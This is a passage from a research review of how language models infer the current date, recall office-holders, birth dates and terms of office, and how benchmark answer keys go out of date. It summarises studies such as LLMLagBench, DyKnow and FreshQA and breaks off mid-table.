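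Measuring perplexity also requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which many commercial developers do not provide. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used ordinary questions instead. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025, checked the drafts by hand, and kept 1,713 whose answers would have been hard to predict before the news came out, about seven for each week. One question was when the actor Adan Canto died. The model that had drafted the questions also scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters on 500 questions. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to look for dates after which the average score fell sharply.

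Grok 4's scores on the news questions stayed high until late 2024, in line with xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. Scores for the open model gpt-oss-120b dropped sharply only in September 2023, although OpenAI gave a cutoff in mid-2024. Asking the models for their cutoffs worked badly. Grok 4 answered November 2023 and gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, both earlier than the dates from the news questions.

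Some models had more than one drop. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Gemma 3 27B had drops in February 2023 and May 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these partial cutoffs correspond to stages of training, for example a large first stage with data to early 2023 and a later stage with a smaller amount of newer text.

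Two of their results make that explanation less certain. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 46.8 per cent of the questions about the middle period, compared with 28.7 per cent of the earlier ones. Models were instructed to write "I don't know" when they did not know, so a more cautious model can score lower without having less information. The February 2023 drop also appears within about a week in five models from four companies. The companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training at the same time. A change in the questions around that date, or in the web pages available to all the companies, would more easily explain the shared timing.

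A model can get a term of office wrong when its training data has little coverage of a period. It might have been trained on plenty of text about a governor's inauguration in March 2022 but very little about her resignation in 2024. If its declared year were 2025, it would keep counting her time in office after she had left. This is a recall error, even though the resignation happened before the model's published cutoff.

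### How the date gets into the prompt

Many models receive a date even when the user doesn't type one. The date can come from the *chat template*, code that comes with a model and arranges the user's messages into the form the model expects. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) examined the templates of six open models in *The Date You Didn't Set*. Each template can insert a date and a line stating the model's knowledge cutoff, but the templates differ in what they do when nobody sets the date.

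| Model | Date in the prompt if nobody sets one | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | The computer's current date | December 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 July 2024, on every day | December 2023 |
| SmolLM3 3B | The current date, unless the system message contains an override marker | June 2025 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | The current date, unless the developer writes a system message | April 2024 |
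| Mistral Small 24B | The current date, unless the developer writes a system message | October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-20b | The computer's current date | June 2024 |

Software that leaves Llama 3.1's template unchanged always gives the model 26 July 2024 as the current date. On that date the governor was 53 and had completed two years in office. Even with perfect arithmetic and the correct dates for her birth and the start of her term, a model would therefore give the same figures on 5 December 2026, when the correct answers are 56 and 4. This counts as an anchoring error, but it comes from the template rather than from anything the model learned.

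The Granite and Mistral templates put the date in a default system message. A developer's own system message replaces the default and removes the date, even if the new message is only an instruction to be polite. The model then has no information about the date except what it learned in training.

Developers who use a commercial model usually send their requests through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The provider may apply the template on its own servers. If the provider adds a date, the developer neither controls it nor gets a record of it. If neither of them adds one, the experiments on tense and declared years suggest that the model will answer as if the present were close to its training cutoff. Two products built on the same model could therefore give different ages for the same person on the same day if only one of them puts the date in the prompt.

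Researchers rarely check the date that a model's template inserts into the prompt. Zahran and colleagues looked at eleven widely used software packages and leaderboards for testing models, and none fixes the date by default. In one leaderboard's records, a run from 27 September 2024 had 26 July 2024 in its prompts. They also read 16 conference papers that used models with a date-inserting template, and none gave the date. An unfixed date matters little in a mathematics test, but in a test of people's ages it could make the answer key wrong for the date the model received.

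### Answers that change when only the date changes

A date in the prompt also affects answers to questions unrelated to dates. Zahran and colleagues gave the six models 96 questions from each of four benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, school mathematics, following instructions and writing code. They changed only the date in the system prompt. The models always output the most probable next token, so repeating a run with the same date reproduced every answer, and any difference between two runs had to come from the date.

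The study compared nine realistic test dates between 2024 and 2026. For the median combination of model and benchmark, switching dates changed 6.6 per cent of answers from right to wrong or vice versa. The highest figure was 23.7 per cent. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3 per cent of answers, about as much as changing the number of questions processed at once. Total scores moved by only about 2 percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out.

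In one example, Llama 3.2 3B was asked to solve x² + 1 = 0 in arithmetic where only 0 and 1 exist and 1 + 1 equals 0. It correctly found x = 1 when the prompt contained the date 12 February 2025. When the date was 10 February 2025, it calculated 1² + 1 = 2, did not reduce the 2 to 0, and answered that there was no solution.

This makes experiments on ages harder to interpret. If a model gives 55 with one date in the prompt and 56 with another, it may have used the dates, or the change may be one of these accidental flips. A single pair of dates cannot show which happened. Testing many dates helps, because an age that follows the stated date should change only on the person's birthday, while accidental flips are not tied to birthdays.

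The researchers also searched for the most disruptive dates among about 3.7 million possible date strings, covering every year from 0 to 9999. Only the two Llama models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B fell by 36.5 percentage points on general knowledge when the prompt gave the date as 17 January 3846, and Llama 3.2 3B fell by 18.8 points with 25 February 1941. Most of the loss came from refusals, which accounted for 33 of the 36 answers that changed from right to wrong with the 3846 date. Some of the Llama models' responses questioned the date.

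The stated cutoff contributed to the loss. Llama's template puts "December 2023" directly above the date, so a prompt dated 1941 places the present before the end of the model's knowledge. When the researchers changed the stated cutoff to 1900, the loss with the 1941 date disappeared. But the conflict between the two dates cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B showed no loss when the date was 14 July 3846 instead of 17 January 3846.

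No date between 2024 and 2026 caused a significant loss in any of the six models, so putting the real date in the prompt is unlikely to cause one. Users have still reported deployed assistants disputing an ordinary, correct date.

### Prompts that set an earlier cutoff

Forecasting researchers, by contrast, want a model to ignore everything after a chosen date, including things it learned in training, so that they can test whether it can predict events. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a prompt can make GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B do this. All three are much larger than the models in the experiments on tense.

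The test had three parts. The first had 675 factual questions whose answers had changed over time. For example, a model with a cutoff in 2022 should name Joe Biden as US president, not Donald Trump. The second had 303 questions about the meaning of words that later gained a new one, such as "TikTok", which meant the sound of a clock before the app existed. The third had 689 questions about the consequences of events after the cutoff. A model with a cutoff in 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 had not yet happened.

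The prompts worked for about 82.5 per cent of the factual questions and 70.0 per cent of the word meanings, but for only 19.2 per cent of the questions about consequences. The factual result suggests that a date in the prompt can help a model choose between two office-holders when its training data contain both. However, the questions offered only two answers, and choosing between them is easier than producing a name unprompted. Moving a model back in time is also easier than moving it forward, since a model with data to June 2025 cannot name a governor who took office in 2026, whatever date the prompt gives.

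An age that the model mentions in passing may be closer to the Olympics question, where a memorised value, 2021, competes with the value that follows from the stated date. An age from an old article likewise competes with the age that follows from a birth date and today's date. If the comparison holds, a date in the prompt would often fail to change the age. But counting birthdays is much simpler than imagining a world without a pandemic, so the success rate for ages could be well above 19.2 per cent.

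Reasoning models did much better on these questions. DeepSeek R1 succeeded on 70 to 72 per cent of them and OpenAI's o3 on 48 to 53 per cent, compared with 14 to 20 per cent for GPT-4o, depending on which of two prompts the model received. The gap was small on the factual questions. Reasoning before answering seems to help a model apply the stated date to things that depend on it.

Prompts can produce some of the same benefit. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tested two recall-based prompts, Self-Recall and Question-Recall, on three models. They did better than asking for the answer directly or asking the model to think step by step, and the improvement was largest on questions about consequences. Using Self-Recall and then Question-Recall worked best across a range of cutoffs. A comparable prompt for a profile would have the model write down the person's birth date and today's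 date before the first sentence, but neither study tried this on ages.

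## Tests of recalled dates and office-holders against dated records

Giving a model today's date doesn't correct a misremembered birth date or a missing resignation. Researchers test this recall against dated records, which list everyone who has held a post with the start and end of each term. They usually test whether the model can name the office-holder and only rarely whether it can give the dates, although age and time in office depend on those dates.

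### Outdated names in DyKnow

Mousavi and colleagues picked subjects that probably appear often in training data, so their benchmark tests models under favourable conditions. Of its 130 facts, 78 are about the heads of state and government of 47 countries, 28 are about athletes' teams, and 24 are about who runs companies and other organisations. The questions are in the present tense and give no date. The table shows five of the 24 models.

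| Model | Correct (%) | Outdated (%) | Irrelevant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 26 | 42 | 32 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 57 | 35 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57 | 36 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 76 | 14 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 13 | 7 |

Each model answered three wordings of every question. A fact counted as correct if any of the three answers was correct, and as outdated if none was correct but at least one was outdated. Most models often gave different answers to different wordings, so these scores overstate how well the models would do for people, who usually ask only once. The rule also makes outdated answers look more common than irrelevant ones, because a set of answers naming one former president and two invented people counts as outdated.

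The two versions of Llama 3 share their main training, but the Instruct version was also trained to follow instructions, and its prompt asked for the name only. It gave the current answer for about 25 more of the 130 facts than the base version. Instruction training is unlikely to have taught it that many recent appointments and transfers, so the base version had probably stored many of the newer names but produced older ones. Llama 2 did not show this difference, as both of its versions scored 51 per cent.

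Mousavi and colleagues also plotted the years in which each model's answers had been true. For OpenELM 1.1B, a small model from 2024, those years ran from 2006 to 2020, with most between 2012 and 2016. Some spread is unavoidable because terms start in different years, but such a range is hard to reconcile with a single assumed present date.

### Five classes of answer about a post

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, used many more subjects and a finer classification. They wrote 3,511 questions about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. Each question names a year from 2010 to 2026, and the answers come from a copy of Wikidata made on 27 April 2026. They tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

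A fact f has changed, or "drifted", for a model if

a(f, training cutoff) ≠ a(f, date of the Wikidata copy)

where a(f, t) is the right answer at time t. In practice, a question gets the "changed" label if the right answer for its year took up the post after the cutoff. The classes combine this label with the model's answer. The examples are from Llama 2 7B, whose cutoff was September 2022.

| Class | Changed since the cutoff? | What the model names | Example |
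|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Head of the Bank of England in 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | A holder whose time ended before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba (correct: Sharp) |
| Stale-recall | Yes | A holder whose time ended before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) |
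| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the record | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) |

A program assigns the classes by fixed rules, without a human or grading model. It puts the answer in lower case, removes punctuation and compares it with the names on the record in five ways, starting with an exact match, then looser ones such as a surname, and ending with a single distinctive word. It uses the first comparison that succeeds, then checks the matched holder's term against the cutoff. An ambiguous match counts as no match, so if a club had had two coaches with the same surname, an answer that gave only the surname would probably count as a confabulation, even if one of the two was the right answer.

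Suppose the governor had left office in January 2026, after the model's June 2025 cutoff. If the model named her as governor in December 2026, its answer would be obsolete-current. Naming her predecessor, who left in March 2022, would be stale-recall, and naming a senator who had never been governor would be a confabulation. Only the obsolete-current answer follows directly from the cutoff. Tuchel left Paris Saint-Germain in December 2020, 21 months before Llama 2's cutoff, so text about his successors had plenty of time to reach the training data.

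All six models produced more confabulations than stale-recall and obsolete-current answers combined. Llama 2 produced 864 confabulations, compared with 190 stale-recall and 165 obsolete-current answers. Mousavi and colleagues, who chose famous subjects and accepted the best of three answers, usually found the reverse. Wrong answers were also common where nothing had changed. The best model on those questions, Gemma 2 9B, gave the right name for only about 24 per cent of them. When a small model gives a wrong answer about an obscure post, the most likely reason is that it never learned the right one.

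### Signs of a changed fact inside the model

Elbadry and colleagues then looked for a sign of outdated answers in the models' *activations*, the numbers that a model computes on the way to its answer. For each model they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the activations and gives a score for whether the fact has changed. They tested it on facts that it had not met in training and measured its success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

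AUROC = P(score of a changed fact > score of an unchanged fact)

for one fact of each kind drawn at random. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.83 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.95 for Llama 2, so for Llama 2 the changed fact would get the higher score in about 95 out of 100 such pairs.

Eleven methods that look for signs of uncertainty or error had average scores between 0.49 and 0.57 across the six models. The best single result, 0.75 for a method called semantic entropy probes on Gemma 2 2B, had a wide margin of error. The methods failed partly because models can be confident about outdated names. *Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. It averaged 1.12 for stable-correct answers, 1.99 for stale-recall answers and 2.93 for confabulations. A threshold on entropy missed 55 per cent of stale-recall answers.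 Asking the same question several times does not help much, because the model tends to repeat the same outdated name. An outdated age could also pass this kind of consistency check if the model repeated it each time.

The researchers trained and tested the probe only on years after the model's cutoff. Otherwise, it could do well from the year alone, since a question about 2012 can't have an answer that changed after 2022. Without this restriction, AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98.

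The researchers also put the same questions to pairs of models when a post had changed hands between the two models' cutoffs. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score in 97.5 to 99.8 per cent of cases. They conclude that the probe detects what each model knows rather than something in the question. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depend on that model's cutoff, so the scores could also differ if the probes responded partly to the year. The method needs labelled facts and access to a model's activations, and the researchers did not test it on models larger than 9 billion parameters.

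### A newer name that is stored but not preferred

A wrong answer like "Tuchel" doesn't show whether the model has stored the newer name. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 8,746 changes of office between 2010 and 2024. The changes involved heads of state and government, chief executives, coaches and chairs, and the researchers kept only direct handovers in which the outgoing person had served a minimum term.

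The researchers did not let the models write an answer. They compared the probabilities of the older and the newer name after an undated question ("Who is …?") and after one with a date in the newer holder's term ("As of …, who was …?"). They call a case a conflict if

P(older name | undated question) > P(newer name | undated question)

and

P(newer name | dated question) ≫ P(older name | dated question)

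When two names both have tiny probabilities, a model may rank one higher without having learned it. The *recovery filter* therefore keeps a change only if the newer name's average log-probability per token after the dated question is at least −3, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 per cent per token. The filter kept 28 per cent of the changes for the smallest model and 66 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

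The researchers then tried two other prompts on the conflicts. In one, they put a short date before the question, and in the other, they told the model to answer with the most up-to-date fact.

| Model | Conflicts (% of changes kept by the filter) | Newer name preferred after a date (% of conflicts) | Newer name preferred after the instruction (% of conflicts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.1 | 61.4 | 41.6 |
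| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1 | 78.2 | 27.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 8.5 | 79.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 80.5 | 19.3 |

Giving a date therefore works much better than asking the model to be up to date. But the 61 to 81 per cent includes only cases where one dated question had already brought out the newer name, so it measures how often a second way of giving the date also works. For Llama 3.1 it covers about 480 of the 8,746 changes, whereas in every model the older name had the higher probability for 53 to 54 per cent of all changes when the question gave no date. When the researchers let the models write freely, no method reliably produced the newer name, and the base models often produced no name at all.

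Conflicts are hard to classify as recall or anchoring errors. Putting a date in the prompt corrects them, as it would correct an anchoring error, so the model must have learned the newer name. But a conflict can occur even when the model doesn't assume an old year is the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues found models whose verb tenses implied a recent year while they named leaders from several years earlier. If a model did assume an old year, the error should affect every post that had changed hands since then, but Hossain and colleagues found conflicts scattered among facts and models. Of the 1,287 changes that produced a conflict in at least one of the four models, only six did so in all four. In this respect conflicts look more like recall errors, which affect one fact at a time. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the older name wins because more of the training text contains it, but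 they tested this only indirectly. In three of the models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, which would fit this explanation if the training text still mentioned the older holders more often.

If a successor had replaced the governor in January 2025, five months before the model's cutoff, a model with this conflict would still name the former governor when asked who is governor. It might count her time in office to June 2025 and add that she has served for three years, although she had completed only two when she left. Including a date in the prompt could lead the model to name the successor.

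A trained probe was little help in finding these conflicts, with an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.66 for telling them from other questions. This is consistent with the much better figures from Elbadry and colleagues, because their probe was used to detect facts that had changed after the cutoff, whereas a conflict requires the newer name to be in the training data.

### How a stated year selects a name

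Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how four models use the year in prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it can update what it has computed for one word with information from earlier words. The researchers blocked this flow of information between chosen words and measured how much less likely the right answer became.

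They found that the year affects the model's answer by two routes. In one, the year changes the model's representation of the name in the early and middle layers, so that "Ronaldo" makes Real Madrid more likely for 2010 and Juventus more likely for 2020. In the other, information about the year passes directly to the last word of the prompt from the middle layers onwards, and later layers use it to make one club more likely. The model used both routes for most prompts, and their effects added up.

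The experiment used only facts that a model got right for at least two years with different answers. It therefore explains how a model uses a date successfully, but not how often it does so. In both routes, the model also ends by choosing among stored names. It can't choose the governor's age this way, because a model with data to June 2025 can't have stored 56 as the correct age. It can get that number only by calculating or by chance.

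### Recall for different kinds of post

How accurately a model recalls who held a post depends heavily on the post. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models. When the question gave the start and end of a term, they averaged 80 per cent for heads of state, 56 for companies, 43 for athletes and 26 for other organisations. GPT-4o scored 75.8 per cent overall, and 72.0 per cent when the question gave only one day within the term, as in "Who served as the CEO of Apple on 1 January 1998?"

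In one of the tasks, the model has to put two past holders of a post, or two of an athlete's former teams, in chronological order. GPT-4o got 95.1 per cent right when the question included the dates and 87.0 per cent when it gave only the names and the model had to recall the dates. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 94.7 to 79.3 per cent. A model can get the order right with dates that are several years off, so the names-only scores don't show that it could say how long someone served.

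Text supplied with a question can override what a model learned in training. Zhu and colleagues gave models an accurate paragraph about the current holder of a post and then asked who had held it on an earlier date. GPT-4o's score fell to 57.3 per cent, and Phi-4's fell from 47.8 to 10.0 per cent. Scores fell less when the paragraph was old and the question was about the present, but GPT-4o still dropped from 70.5 to 61.8 per cent. An old profile of the governor could cause a model to get her age wrong in the same way.

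The benchmark also includes questions that no model could answer, such as who will be US president in June 2050. GPT-4o correctly answered "Unknown" to 99.4 per cent of questions about dates in the distant future, while Llama 3 8B did so for only 2.0 per cent. A question about who holds an office a year after the cutoff is harder to recognise as unsafe to answer, because the person who held it at the cutoff may well still hold it.

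### Recalled birth dates and starts of term

In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark that checks dates as well as names in models' answers. One question is which president of Brazil left office exactly four months before 1 May 2019. The answer is Michel Temer, and the benchmark also checks whether the response gives the end of his term as 1 January 2019. Across the tests, the eight models gave the right name with a wrong date in 21.7 per cent of cases on average.

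In one example, a model correctly named the king of Sweden but gave the wrong start date for his reign. Carl XVI Gustaf came to the throne on 15 September 1973, so on 5 December 2026 he has reigned for 53 completed years. A model that put the start a year late would give 52, even if it had today's date right and subtracted correctly. Tests that score only the name would not detect this error.

In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested 31 models on 2,000 questions from Wikidata, about people and many other subjects. The best model, GPT-4, got 65.9 per cent exactly right after seeing ten example questions with answers. Models did worse when the answer was a date or a number than when it was a name, and much worse on subjects in the bottom quarter by Wikipedia page views than on those in the top quarter. Developers have since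 replaced all of these models, but famous people's birth dates appear more often in training text, so the gap probably persists at a higher level of accuracy.

A test of how fame affects a model's recall of birth dates should use the same dates for more and less famous people. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) describes four sets of 100 people, sorted by how often their names appear in a sample of about 3.6 billion words of web text. Names in the first set appear at least 2,000 times, and those in the last appear 5 to 19 times. The sets have matching birth dates; for example, the eighteenth person in each was born on 27 September 1972. A difference in accuracy between the sets therefore can't come from some dates being easier to guess. The design would also suit a test of ages, because matched people are the same age while they are all alive.

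Models often get part of a birth date right. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked four models for the birth and death dates of 1,640 prominent people, repeating each question 20 times with some randomness in the answers. They looked for the most precise date that at least 16 answers shared. For example, the answers for Albert Einstein might differ in the day and month but share the year 1879. They then trained each model to give only the part of the date that its answers had shared.

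This raised accuracy on dates by 9.1 percentage points (Qwen3.5 9B) to 42.1 points (LFM2.5 1.2B, the smallest model). A correct but less precise answer counted as correct, so the gain suggests that many of the smallest model's wrong dates had been right about the year, decade or century. Ellinger and Groh point out that agreement doesn't guarantee that the shared part is true, because a model can repeat the same wrong date every time. The same problem limits an experiment in *Can I understand what I create?* (2024), in which models had to name a celebrity born on each of 100 dates and, in a separate conversation, say whether that person was born on that day. The models were usually consistent, but a model with a wrong birth date would be consistent too.

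An error in the birth year affects a person's calculated age more than an error in the day or month. If a governor was born on 14 September 1970 and a model gives 14 October 1970, it will get her age wrong on only 30 days of the year. If it knows only the year and fills in 1 January, her age will be too high from 1 January to 13 September, which is 256 days in a normal year. If it has the right day and month but gives the year as 1971, her age will be wrong every day. A benchmark that requires the exact date counts all three mistakes equally, so a low score on birth dates doesn't necessarily mean that most ages would be wrong.

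Recall also depends on the calendar used in the question. Japan numbers years by the emperor's reign as well as by the Western calendar, so 1970 is also Shōwa 45. In *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025), all models recalled the birth years of Japanese people better in the Western calendar than in the Japanese one, including models developed mainly for Japanese. A model that gives the wrong year in the Japanese calendar may therefore have stored the right birth year but converted it incorrectly.

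*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tests whether models can recall the year of each historical event before having them put the events in order. It drops any event whose year the model gets wrong, to keep recall errors out of the ordering test. The same check with birth dates would leave only people whose ages the model could work out. Checking terms of office would need fuller records than the study's, which give complete birth dates for US presidents but only the years their presidencies began and ended.

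### A right name with a wrong number

The studies of office-holders count a fact as changed only when someone new takes over. If the governor is still in office on 5 December 2026, a model with data to June 2025 that names her is correct under Mousavi and colleagues' method and stable-correct under Elbadry and colleagues' method. Hossain and colleagues' benchmark would record no change. Yet the model may say that she is 54 and has completed three years in office, when she is 56 and has completed four.

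GPT-4 gave the current answer for 80 per cent of the facts in Mousavi and colleagues' test. Its training data ended in April 2023, and the answers it had to match were from 18 December 2023. If it had given ages as of the end of April, they would have been a year too low for about 64 per cent of the leaders it named correctly, assuming birthdays fall evenly over the year.

Elbadry and colleagues' formula could cover ages, since the governor was 54 at the cutoff and is 56 now, but their four kinds of fact don't include any. Adding ages would give their probe little to distinguish, because every living person's age has changed a year after the cutoff, and AUROC requires unchanged facts for comparison. The probe they trained on changes of office-holder wouldn't help either, because it should give the governor a low score for as long as she stays in office. An assistant that searched the web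 only when that score was high would not look up her age or her time in office.

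## Benchmarks that ask about the present, and how their answer keys age

People usually ask "Who was the governor before this one?" or "How old is she?" without giving a date. To answer, a model has to recall dates, decide what the current date is and, for an age, subtract. Some benchmarks use such questions, which are closer to ordinary use than tests of a single step, but a wrong answer could come from any of the steps. The benchmarks' answer keys also go out of date, which can cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

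### Current and previous holders of a post

Meem and colleagues built PAT-Questions from nine kinds of dated fact in Wikidata, such as a person's employer, a team's head coach and a country's head of government. Each kind has one question about the current answer and one about the previous answer. The 2,882 one-hop questions need a single fact, as in "Who was the previous head of the government of India?" The 3,290 two-hop questions ask for a further fact about the first answer. For example, to name the spouse of Indonesia's current head of state, a model must first identify the head of state. In December 2023 the right answer was Iriana, the wife of Joko Widodo, but it became outdated when he left office in October 2024.

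Every question comes with a database query that finds its answer. For a current post, the query selects entries with a start date and either no end date or an end date in the future, and lists the latest start date first. For a previous post, it selects the entry that ended most recently. Anyone can run the queries again to update the answer key, and Meem and colleagues promised to do so every quarter. The method relies on volunteers to enter the changes, so if a governor resigns and nobody records it, the updated key will still name her.

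The benchmark has one answer key for December 2021 and another for December 2023. GPT-3.5, the best of the five general-purpose models tested, got 11.7 per cent of the one-hop questions and 9.3 per cent of the two-hop questions right against the 2023 key. When it also received passages from a web search, its one-hop score rose to 15.5 per cent but its two-hop score fell to 7.6 per cent. The search performed poorly, and its top five passages had a recall of only 19.2 per cent for one-hop questions and 15.4 per cent for two-hop questions.

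Passages could also lead a model to answer for the wrong period. Llama 2 correctly named Manmohan Singh as India's previous head of government without passages, but named Narendra Modi, the current one, when it had them. When asked which team the footballer José Sosa had played for before his current one, all five models with passages named Estudiantes de La Plata, his club at the time, instead of Fenerbahçe, the answer in the key.

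Meem and colleagues also told four models to assume it was December 2021, to make the test fairer to those with older training data. The table gives the four models' one-hop scores against the 2021 answer key.

| Model | No date in the prompt (% correct) | "Assume it is now December 2021" (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.6 | 10.5 |

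The date helped a little, but about nine in ten answers were still wrong. Most of the time the models seem not to have recalled the fact at all, so a wrong assumption about the current date was probably not their main problem.

These scores are now old, and a later study suggests that models have become much better at chaining facts together. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, gave nine models 1,433 questions that need several facts, without web search. GPT-5.1 scored between 53.9 and 86.2 per cent on the six sets of questions. But they removed questions with words such as "currently" and "now" from most of the sets, so the result is weak evidence of how well models answer questions that depend on the present.

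### Wrong answers by colour

Meem and colleagues colour-coded sample answers to show whether and how they were wrong. Green answers are correct, and blue ones were correct at a different time. Orange answers get the first hop of a multi-hop question right but give a wrong final answer or none. Red answers are completely false.

Three of the models named Quim Torra as Catalonia's current head of government when the answer key listed Pere Aragonès, which fits the description of blue. When asked for the spouse of Indonesia's head of state, Falcon-7B named Widodo himself, which fits the description of orange. Orange is the most useful of these colours for finding errors because it distinguishes a model that got halfway from one that failed at the first step. A similar label for ages could mark responses that give the right birth date but the wrong age.

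The colours leave out answers in which a model declines to name anyone. Meem and colleagues put 50 two-hop questions to two services with web access, New Bing and a version of GPT-4. New Bing got 9 right and failed on the other 41. GPT-4 got 6 right and 6 wrong, and for the remaining 38 it replied that the information was unavailable. New Bing was slightly more accurate, but GPT-4 gave only six false answers.

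### Outdated details beside a correct answer

FreshQA, a set of about 600 hand-written questions from 2023, has two grading modes. The relaxed mode checks only the main answer. The strict mode also requires the rest of the response to be true and up to date.

Suppose a user asks on 5 December 2026 who the governor is, and the model names her correctly but calls her "the 54-year-old governor" when she is 56. The response passes in relaxed mode but fails in strict mode. Most ages in ordinary prose are unrequested details like this one, so a benchmark with relaxed grading would miss nearly all the errors in them. Strict grading catches them only if the grader checks every detail, including those not in the answer key.

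When the age is the main answer, the grade in both modes depends on the key. One FreshQA question asks for the age of the oldest verified living person, and its key lists two ages. Listing two consecutive ages keeps a correct model from losing marks just after a birthday, but it also accepts an answer that is a year out of date. If the key for the governor listed 55 and 56, a model that took late 2025 as the present would pass in both modes.

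The age of the oldest living person is also unusual because it can fall. Inah Canabarro Lucas was 116 when she died in April 2025, and her successor, Ethel Caterham, was 115. A model without information about Lucas's death would have given too high an age.

Meem and colleagues point out that FreshQA's creators update its answers by hand. That takes more work than running a query, but a person can notice a death that is not yet in the database.

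### Dates rewritten as "years ago"

Questions can also refer to the present without using the word "current". A model's answer to "Who was governor four years ago?" depends on the date it counts back from. If the question is asked on 5 December 2026, four years ago was December 2022, when the current governor was already in office. A model that counts back from June 2025 to June 2021 names her predecessor.

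Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, tested such wording on 3,000 questions about events in the news between 1987 and 2007. They replaced the year at the end of each question with a phrase such as "17 years ago", and in a separate test they removed the year altogether. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly in their original form but got wrong after the year was replaced or removed.

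| Model | Correct answers lost with "years ago" (%) | Correct answers lost with no year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 41.0 | 48.9 |
| Command R+ | 34.3 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4 | 29.7 | 46.9 |
| Jamba 1.5 | 29.1 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.9 | 46.1 |

Llama 3.1 did about as badly with "years ago" as with no year, so the phrase seems to have given it almost no useful information. GPT-4 and Gemma 2 clearly benefited from it. Every model kept more than half of its correct answers when the year was missing, so many of the questions did not need one.

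Neither poor arithmetic nor an outdated answer about the current year easily explains the losses. Wallat and colleagues checked that the models could answer "What year was 5 years ago?", and they calculated the number of years to use in each question from the answer to "What year do we have?" If they used each model's own answer, the phrase matched the year that model gave as the present. The models may therefore have been able to do the arithmetic and state a current year, but failed to combine the two when answering a question about something else. Some of the loss could also come from rewording alone, since the table counts answers that became wrong but not answers that became right.

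Putting a year back into the question raised GPT-4's score. On 1,000 new questions, it scored 27.8 per cent when the question had no date, 32.3 per cent when it used "years ago" and 42.2 per cent when it gave the year. Software that has access to today's date could add the year to a user's question before passing it to the model.

Another of their tests reversed the questions to ask for the date instead of the name. GPT-4 correctly answered 31.4 per cent of the questions in their usual form, but only 16.5 per cent in both forms. A model that can name the office-holder for a given year may be unable to give the dates when that person held the post.

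### Five benchmarks with outdated keys

Most benchmarks have no system for updating their answers. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked five popular ones. SelfAware, published in 2023, still gives China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it, so a model that answers "India" is marked wrong.

The researchers first used a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, to pick out *time-sensitive* questions, which have a factual answer that can change. They then searched the web on 18 and 19 July 2025 for the current answers, put the questions to eight models, and had a language model judge whether two answers stated the same fact. Their three measures cover only the time-sensitive questions:

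Dataset Drift Score = share of questions where key ≠ current answer

Evaluation Misleading Rate = share of questions where response = current answer and response ≠ key

Temporal Alignment Gap = (share where response = current answer) − (share where response = key)

Suppose the key gives the governor's age as 54 and the current answer is 56. The question counts towards the drift score whatever the model answers. A response of 56 raises both the misleading rate and the alignment gap. A response of 54 lowers the gap, and a response of 55 changes neither, because it matches neither the key nor the current answer. The table shows the drift scores, along with the misleading rate for GPT-4o-mini.

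| Benchmark | Year | Questions | Time-sensitive (%) | Drift score (%) | Misleading rate for GPT-4o-mini (%) |
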